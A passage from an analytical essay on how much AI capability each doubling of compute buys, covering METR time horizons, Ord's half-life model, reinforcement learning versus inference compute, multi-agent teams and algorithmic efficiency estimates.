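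The models' accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, whereas the arithmetic assumes it stays constant. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models did better when the earlier answers were all correct, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect over 100 turns in that case, but increasing model size didn't eliminate self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering didn't show the effect.

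In a final experiment, the researchers gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add with at least 80% accuracy. Answering directly, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) couldn't add more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about 0.01% per step and Claude 4 Sonnet's about 0.05%. On a test of single steps, they would have scored 99.99% and 99.95%, which most readers would have considered a tie, even though GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long. This is the paper's best evidence for its title. But the models come from different companies and differ in much more than compute, and adding numbers leaves out most of what makes real work difficult.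 Sinha and colleagues call progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks, where a model may also have room to notice and undo a mistake.

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, because real jobs don't come divided into equal steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on three collections of tasks. The collections cover software and research tasks that take people between 1 second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits an S-curve of the model's success against the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time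 at which that curve crosses 50%.

"20% longer" has a definite meaning on this scale, but equal ratios may not mean equal progress, because the measured horizons depend on which tasks METR includes. METR (2026) reported in January that moving to a new set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The measured ratio between GPT-5 and the older models therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

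Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. An agent (a model that carries out a task on its own with software tools) might have a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/T), where T is the 50% horizon. T is like a radioactive half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is the same model as the chain of fallible steps, with human minutes in place of steps.

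In the model, the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could complete only 10-minute tasks with a 99% success rate.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each doubling of compute lengthened every horizon by 20%. Raising success on a given task from 50% to 80% would take about 6 doublings, or 74 times the compute. Raising it from 50% to 99% would take about 23 doublings, or roughly ten million times the compute. A 20% longer horizon is therefore a substantial gain only for a user who can tolerate frequent failures.

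### How well the half-life model holds up

Ord offered a constant failure rate as a good approximation for one set of tasks and asked for proper statistical tests. The approximation worked reasonably well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, against a predicted 19. It did much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The 50% horizon was the highest METR had recorded, while the 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the success rate used.

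Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model that allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. The fits suggested that agents become less likely to fail at any given point as they get further into a task. Ord accepted this and withdrew his hypothesis. Compared with his model, agents do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, which is a drawback for users who need short tasks done reliably.

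A mix of easy and hard tasks could also produce this curve, a possibility Ord had already raised in a footnote to the original paper. If half of all tasks were hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half were easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, overall success would be 75% on 10-minute tasks, 47% on 100-minute tasks and 25% on 1,000-minute tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 75% at 10 minutes would give only 6% at 100. Successes on long tasks would come almost entirely from the easy group, so the failure rate would appear to fall with time even though it was constant within every task.

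Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length can't show which explanation is right, and proposed using repeated runs instead. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent should succeed twice in a row on 30-minute tasks as often as it succeeds once on 60-minute tasks, because in both cases it has to work for 60 minutes without failing. If the rate rises during a task, two successes on the shorter tasks should be more common.

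In METR's older data, five frontier models showed the second pattern, which counts against Hamilton's reading. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao's test also assumes that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, and he notes that human time may be only a loose measure of difficulty. So the data don't yet show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

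This matters most to developers at high reliability, where there is little data and estimates depend mostly on the choice of curve. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord points out that Hamilton's curve and METR's differ by a factor of 20 on the length of the 99% horizons. Nobody can say with confidence how much doubling compute helps users who need 99% reliability.

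### Where the trends stand

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that METR's 50% horizon for frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

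Marcus reports in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the figure had reached sixteen hours, for Claude Mythos, by May 2026. The most recent estimates are very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because, as Lee explains, the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. The horizon has no maximum in principle, but a finite set of tasks limits how high a horizon can be measured in practice, much as an ordinary test can't measure ability beyond a score of 100%.

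Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. He's right that a stricter bar would leave more room for improvement on the same tasks, but it would also give shorter horizons, and the gap between horizons at the two success rates has varied from model to model. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. Such a gap is plausible because METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check. If it exists, even a correctly measured 20% gain in the horizon could be a smaller gain in real work.

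The newest evidence on the ECI concerns one company, Anthropic, where METR spent August to October 2026 examining internal data. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the index the company uses, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* identifies that index as the ECI. It also notes that the estimate includes unreleased models, and that the acceleration is harder to see without them. METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the finding properly.

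The horizon and ECI trends both show progress per year, not per unit of compute. Dividing them by the growth in compute overstates the return to training compute, because it includes the effects of everything else that improved over the same years. For example, a doubling time of 131 days means the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, while training compute doubles about 2.3 times. That gives 1.2 doublings of the horizon for each doubling of compute, which would be better than linear. But some of that progress came from other changes, such as better methods and heavier spending on running the models, and Ord suspects the heavier spending is lifting METR's trend. In the Anthropic case, according to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

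METR has also tried a measure that accounts for spending, called the "expenditure horizon." The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated the human cost at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but calls this figure very uncertain. Six models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The budget covers running the agent and its experiments, but not the compute used to train the agent.

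## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on running the model

The scaling laws for prediction error describe only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, or for inference, which is running the model. An agent that can spend $10,000 on a task has more chances to get it right than the same agent with $10, so rising scores may partly reflect more spending on inference.

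In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics or coding tasks, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The model can find methods that nobody wrote down for it. But it may write thousands of tokens and then get a single verdict of right or wrong, whereas in pre-training it gets a correction at every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

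Extra compute at inference allows longer reasoning, repeated attempts, or several copies working on one job, without changing the model. This is linked to RL spending, because RL taught models to make good use of long reasoning. In one early example, Ord found that RL let a model reason productively at about 30 times the length, and that the extra length contributed far more to the gain than better use of each token. The RL added roughly 1% to the cost of training, but a task that uses 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much on every run.

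### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis hides

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics contest. One plotted accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both charts use a logarithmic scale for compute, and the points climb along a fairly straight line, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor.

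By Ord's reading of the inference chart, 100 times the compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. On a straight line between those points, the returns are:

| Inference compute | Accuracy | Extra compute since the row above | Points gained per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – | – |
| 10 | 50% | 9 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 80% | 90 | 0.33 |

The second 30 points took ten times as much compute as the first 30. On a linear axis, the same line would make half of its rise in the first tenth of the chart's width and rise slowly over the rest.

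Each doubling of compute adds about 9 percentage points of accuracy. A model that starts at 20% gets 45% more right answers, but one that starts at 71% gets only 13% more. The relative gain per doubling drops below 20% once the model gets about 45% of the questions right. The trend can't continue through another tenfold increase in compute, which would take accuracy to 110%. Ord treats it as the middle of an S-curve. He finds that a climb from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase is fairly common across models and tests, although some combinations level off sooner.

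### Ten times the RL for three times the reasoning

The line on the RL chart is about half as steep as the one on the inference chart, with 100 times the compute raising accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. If a tenfold increase in RL compute adds half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute, then multiplying RL compute by R raises accuracy as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of R. Doubling RL compute is therefore equivalent to using about 41% more inference compute, and multiplying RL compute by 10,000 is equivalent to multiplying inference compute by 100.

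Ord checked this against OpenAI's later charts. One of them, for another version of the AIME, shows three tenfold increases in RL compute for o1 and a fourth for its successor, o3. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over the four increases, an average of 15.5 points each, which is close to half of the 30 points for inference. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. On two other tests, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This fits the rule if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL, which Ord assumed but OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

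Ord also made what he calls an educated guess about pre-training. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. Earlier estimates treated such a step as equivalent to about 1,000 times the inference compute, which by his rule is equivalent to a million times the RL compute.

Companies scaled up RL anyway because they started with so little of it. When RL compute is 1% of pre-training compute, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. When the two are equal, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. Ord thought in October 2025 that the other leading developers were not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase would end the period in which RL gains required little extra compute.

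The exchange rate is probably only approximate. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer their scale, and the xAI chart had no numbers at all. Nearly all of his evidence comes from one company's models, and much of it from one kind of exam. The rate also reflects the training methods of 2024 and 2025, so better training problems or a more efficient RL procedure could change it.

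A deeper objection is that the comparison understates RL's contribution. Without RL, the early models could not have used 30 times as many tokens productively, so some of the gain from longer reasoning is also a gain from RL. Ord accepts that enabling longer reasoning may be RL's most important legacy. His rate applies to a developer who already has a reasoning model and is choosing between more RL and more tokens, and it doesn't measure the value of the RL that produced that model.

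Progress continued after Ord wrote. METR's 50% time horizon roughly quadrupled in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. This is evidence against his argument if it is read as implying that capabilities should already have stalled. It doesn't refute the exchange rate, because more inference compute, better methods or more pre-training could each have lengthened the horizon.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

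Before reasoning models existed, Epoch's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that, on most language tasks, a developer could cut training compute by about a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much compute at inference.

Villalobos and Atkinson found that inference compute can replace much more training compute when a program can easily check the answers, as with code that has automatic tests. Suppose a model solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts. The chance of at least one success is 9.5% with 100 attempts and 18% with 200, so returns are almost linear at first. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and each further doubling adds less. On such tasks, they thought five or six extra orders of magnitude of compute at inference could replace three or four in training. Without such a check, somebody still has to find the right answer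 among the wrong ones, and most of this advantage disappears.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) repeated the exercise with reasoning models. He grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more compute at inference.

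The two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4 (a factor of 25). Both values fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave, so the broad finding still holds, but the second digit of 1.4 is not very reliable.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If developers had enlarged their models and training data in equal proportion, the models trained with a tenth of the compute would be about 3.2 times smaller. Generating 14 times as many tokens would take about 4.5 times as many operations, and 25 times as many would take about 8 times. Inference would then be a better substitute for training than the figure of 1.4 suggests. However, real models don't follow this assumption closely, and the groups differ in more than training compute.

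Generating more tokens can substitute for training compute only up to a point. In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Beyond that number, a developer has to train a better model to get a better answer. The largest useful token budget has generally grown over time, but the gain per extra token shows no consistent trend.

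The returns to longer reasoning vary widely by task, even between closely related models. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much per additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of using software tools in conversation. He suggests that harder and longer tasks favour the larger model. If so, longer reasoning would be a poor substitute for training on those tasks, where developers would most like one.

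### Whether more thinking can beat the logarithm

There is a mathematical reason to expect weak returns from repeated attempts. Suppose a model makes n independent attempts and a perfect judge picks the best. Let X be the quality of one attempt, and let M be the average of e^(tX) for some positive number t. The largest of n positive numbers can't exceed their sum, so the average of e^(t × best) is at most nM. And because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials,

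average quality of the best attempt ≤ (ln n + ln M) / t

If M is finite, the quality of the best attempt therefore grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts. It grows even more slowly if the quality of attempts follows a bell curve. The best of 10 attempts is then on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2.

The bound fails when exceptionally good attempts are not rare enough. For example, if the share of attempts better than q falls in proportion to q^(−3.8), M is infinite, and each doubling of n raises the quality of the best attempt by 20%, without limit. Research ideas might be distributed like this, with a few worth far more than the rest. But somebody has to recognise the best one, and a checker that is right most of the time will often pick a wrong idea that looks impressive. The bound also applies only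 to independent attempts, whereas a model that reasons in sequence can build on its earlier work.

Some measurements show better-than-linear returns over a limited range. In METR's data on the cost of running agents, a model's time horizon at first rises faster than the compute it uses. On a log-log plot, some of the lines have a slope of about 5, judged by eye. At that slope, doubling the compute would make the horizon 32 times as long, and a 20% longer horizon would take less than 4% more compute. The lines then flatten, and returns become worse than linear.

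The early gains from added compute are probably smaller than the steep part of these curves suggests. The curves show results when a run ends early, and an agent that expected a large budget may have nothing finished when a small one runs out. An agent that knew its budget in advance would probably do better with little compute, which would make the early rise gentler. The steep range does show that cutting compute too far can make a capable agent almost useless.

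### Longer runs on long tasks

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied what happens when agents keep working for hours. They examined ten model versions on 71 tasks in ten categories, including speeding up software, formal mathematics and machine-learning research. Each record gives the best verified score a model had reached by each point in its run.

They fitted a curve in which the odds of the score (the score divided by its distance from the maximum) follow a power law in compute, with an exponent that differs by model and category. This curve fit the results better than a straight line against the logarithm of time in eight of the ten categories. Curves fitted to the earlier part of the runs predicted later category scores to within about 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.

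Averaged over the categories, scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 while running time increased by a factor of 2.5 or 3, depending on the benchmark. Each doubling of running time therefore improved the odds of success by roughly 19% to 23%, or the score by 11% to 13%. If every doubling improves the odds by the same proportion, returns are better than logarithmic while scores are below 50%, because each doubling adds more points than the last, but above 50% each adds fewer as scores approach 100%.

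The average best score so far rose in every interval and every category, even though a growing number of runs had stopped improving. From the first interval to the last, the share of models that improved on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. The average kept rising because a model's best score so far can never fall, so a few improvements are enough to raise it.

Zheng and colleagues then built a rule for stopping a run when its progress suggests that the likely gain isn't worth more compute. Applied to the recorded runs, the rule would have cut running time by about a third and lowered the score by 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other. A developer who can tell which runs to stop gets a much better return on inference than one who doubles the compute for all of them.

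### Many agents at once

A developer can run many agents together instead of letting one work longer. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of work for a single agent.

Naam, writing in October 2026, argues that results like this are weak evidence about the return to adding agents, because they don't show what a smaller team would have done. He reads the available experiments as showing that extra agents mostly speed up the work, while their help with harder problems grows logarithmically or more slowly and may stop growing. He contrasts this with models of AI research that assume much larger returns. In a 2026 model by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling the research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, if the difficulty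 of further progress stays the same.

Naam also cites figures from inside OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If this relationship followed a power law, its exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take over 1,000 times the tokens. This evidence is suggestive at best, because researchers use tokens for many things besides starting experiments, a shortage of chips may have limited the number of experiments, and counting them doesn't show whether the experiments became more useful. Naam says he would like more data and that the returns could change.

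The evidence on speed is firmer. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, performance improved most between one agent and ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that he had no evidence the Navier–Stokes result needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He attributed more than 90% of the success to the underlying model.

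Ord estimates that the pace of work by teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows as the number of agents to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, similar to estimates for human teams. Doubling the number of agents would then make the work 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. A hundred agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one, but would use 4 to 10 times as many agent-hours. One reason for the extra agent-hours, according to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, is that putting more agents on one problem leads to more repetition.

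One recent experiment suggests that teams of agents can add capability as well as speed. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams beat single agents on certain tests even when the single agents had ample time. On one task, only the team ever finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. The evidence so far is a handful of examples, so the result may not hold more widely.

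The distinction may also matter less in research than in an exam. Finishing a month's experiments in a week doesn't make a team more capable, but it may make the next model its developers train more capable. The size of this effect depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts usually account for how fast technology increases the supply of research effort, but neglect how fast it improves our ability to use that much effort in parallel.

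### Paying once or paying every time

Doubling training compute and doubling inference compute could have very different costs even if they brought exactly the same gain. In an invented example, doubling the training compute costs an extra $1 billion and people use the model for 10 billion tasks, so the extra training costs $0.10 a task. If each task costs $0.50 to run, doubling the inference compute by having the model reason for longer costs an extra $0.50 a task, or $5 billion in all. The extra training is cheaper only if people use the model for more than 2 billion tasks, the point at which an extra $0.50 a task adds up to $1 billion.

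The example leaves out two complications. If the developer uses the extra training compute partly to enlarge the model by 41%, each task costs about $0.21 more to run. Doubling the number of tokens also may not improve capability as much as doubling training compute. At the MIRI fellowship's exchange rate of 1.4, matching one doubling of training compute takes 2.6 times as many tokens, which adds $0.82 to each task.

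| Assumptions | Extra running cost per task after more training | Extra cost per task of longer reasoning | Tasks at which total costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains, same model size | $0 | $0.50 | 2.0 billion |
| Equal gains, larger model | $0.21 | $0.50 | 3.4 billion |
| Exchange rate of 1.4, same model size | $0 | $0.82 | 1.2 billion |
| Exchange rate of 1.4, larger model | $0.21 | $0.82 | 1.6 billion |

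The same arithmetic explains why RL could be a good purchase despite its poor scaling. By Ord's rule, doubling RL compute improves a model as much as lengthening its reasoning by 41%, which would add $0.21 to the cost of a $0.50 task. While RL is a small part of training and doubling it costs, say, $10 million, a developer recovers the cost after 48 million tasks, but this rises to 4.8 billion tasks once doubling it costs $1 billion.

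Developers can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for each use. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated from the Chinchilla formula that training a smaller model on much more text could cut the compute per use to about a fifth at the same loss, but would take about 16 times the training compute. They noted that inference over a model's lifetime often takes far more compute than training, which makes this trade attractive for popular models. Models have moved in this direction. Ruiloba Portilla found that they have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size that would minimise loss for their training compute. The best way to split a compute budget between training and running a model therefore depends on how much people will use it.

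The break-even figures don't account for the fact that a developer must pay for a training run before anyone uses the model, but can decide task by task whether longer reasoning is worthwhile. If only one in ten of the 10 billion tasks benefits from twice the reasoning, doubling it for those tasks alone costs $500 million, half the price of the extra training.

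## Separating the effect of compute from better methods and cheaper chips

Developers improve the training procedure, find better data and move to newer chips while also using more compute, so crediting all progress over time to compute overstates its return.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on the ECI, Epoch's combined index of benchmark results, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Together these figures suggest a gain of about 6 points per doubling of compute. A developer who doubled compute but kept the old methods should expect a smaller gain, and how much smaller depends on how fast methods have improved.

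### Effective compute

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods in units of compute. If a new training method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, it has the same effect as tripling the compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, so a 10^26 FLOP run with the new method is equivalent to a 3 × 10^26 FLOP run with the old one.

Researchers commonly estimate how fast efficiency grows in two ways. Some pick a level of capability and track how much training compute models needed to reach it in successive years. Others fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date across many models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the results, including those of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), Scher (2025), and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025).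 The last of these papers, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describes the method behind the ECI.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, tracking fixed capability levels | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Ho and colleagues, simple regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
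| Scher, overall guess | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The ranges are wide mainly because good data are scarce. Developers often keep training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can use them to measure a long trend. Tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed capability level can also give absurd results when only a few models reach that level. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million times in a year.

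Statistical models avoid that problem but depend on their assumptions. Ho and Besiroglu's team assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argued that this could bias their estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of it. None of these estimates fully captures improvements in the later stages of training, where reasoning models made much of their progress. The Epoch AI essay's guess is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

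Better data may account for most of these gains, which people often call algorithmic progress. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities but took only 3% as much compute to train. Researchers normally leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so part of what looks like a gain in efficiency comes from that earlier compute.

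### How much of the frontier's progress came from compute

Comparing models released around the same time helps to separate compute from methods, because those models can draw on the same published research. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and fitted

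ln(odds) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect covers improvements shared across the whole field. The developer effect covers advantages that one company has in all its models, such as better data or engineering, and the model effect is whatever remains.

With period and developer held fixed, each doubling of compute raised the odds of a right answer by about 27%. A model that started at 50% would rise to 56%, which is 12% more right answers. Given the standard error, the true gain in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 42% per doubling. Returns looked weaker for large models. When Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers into halves by training compute, a doubling raised the odds by 39% in the lower half but only 15% in the upper half.

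Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among those from major developers. Developer effects explained 14% to 34% and shared progress 3% to 10%, depending on the sample. Much of the rest came from differences between individual models. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, so they don't measure how much another unit of compute would raise scores. Models near the top of the range had over 1,300 times as much compute as those near the bottom. A factor that varies this much can explain a large share of the differences in scores even if each doubling adds little.

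The researchers also broke down two comparisons between early and late models. The first follows the highest score, and the second follows the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. The contributions are measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds.

| | Highest score | Smallest model to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
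| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | about 5,000 times as much | about a 50th as much |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By this accounting, compute can explain all the progress at the frontier, while better methods cut the compute needed to train a model with modest capabilities by a factor of about 50. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

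That conclusion depends partly on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. But Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an eighth as much. If GPT-4.5 had used the same compute as Grok 4, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2. That would still be most of the total gain of 2.5, but better methods could account for the rest. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates for proprietary models are very uncertain, and they found the same broad pattern after excluding models with such estimates.

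The estimate of shared progress is also rough. By this estimate, a model from the last period, which ended in March 2025, needed about 7.5 times less compute than one from the first, which ended in September 2023. The midpoints of these periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the compute needed fell by an average factor of about 3.5 per year. But the estimate shows no gain after the middle period. Methods probably kept improving in 2024, so the estimate may be missing progress that came through particular developers. The researchers also left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use when they answer.

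### Small new models and large old ones

Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that bigger isn't always better, a question she also raised in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Llama-3 8B and Aya 23 8B, each with about 8 billion parameters, outperform Falcon 180B and BLOOM 176B, which have more than 20 times as many. According to Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker found that this was a systematic trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation, training on instructions and human preferences, and letting models reason in steps.

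These comparisons show that methods improved a lot, but they don't show that scale had stopped helping. The small models are newer, so they had better methods as well as fewer parameters. Hooker's examples therefore don't isolate the return to scale, which would require training a small and a large model with the same methods. If methods improve quickly enough, new small models will beat old large ones even when every doubling of compute is still worthwhile.

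Parameter counts are also a poor guide to compute. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much as a 176-billion-parameter model if it trains on 22 times as much text. When a small model outperforms a larger one, some of its apparent advantage may come from the compute used to train it on more text.

Hooker's argument is stronger as advice about where to spend the next dollar. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th, a gap equivalent to more than five doublings of compute. Some of the gap reflects models built for different purposes, and some may be unrepeatable luck. But a company with a gap that large might gain more from finding out the reason for it than from doubling compute.

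Comparing two models can give a misleading picture of the effect of compute when they also differ in other ways, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 do. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5, the later model, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Yet on Ho and colleagues' original scale, which Epoch later converted to the ECI, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. That difference is about equal to a year of progress at the frontier and, by the researchers' own conversion, corresponds to a time horizon about eight times as long.

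The obvious explanation is that GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.5, is a reasoning model. Its score comes from a setting that allowed extensive reasoning, so part of the gain came from inference compute. GPT-4.5's training compute may also have helped its successors. Epoch AI's essay raises the possibility that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a reasoning model released before GPT-5, from GPT-4.5. A developer could therefore get a poor return from a very large model as a product but a good return from using it to train other models.

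### Capability gained per doubling

A rough estimate of the return to compute requires dividing progress between compute and methods. Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points a year, a round figure slightly above Epoch's latest estimate. Training compute grows fivefold a year, which is log2(5) = 2.32 doublings. If methods also become 3 times as efficient each year, that adds log2(3) = 1.58 doublings, for a total of 3.9 doublings of effective compute. Each doubling then adds 15 / 3.9 = 3.8 points to the ECI.

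The table repeats this for other rates of efficiency growth. The last column uses Epoch's rough rule, given when it launched the index, that a 5-point increase corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Doublings of effective compute a year | ECI points per doubling | Increase in time horizon per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 6.5 | 145% |
| 3× | 3.9 | 3.8 | 70% |
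| 6× | 4.9 | 3.1 | 53% |
| 10× | 5.6 | 2.7 | 45% |
| 50× | 8.0 | 1.9 | 30% |

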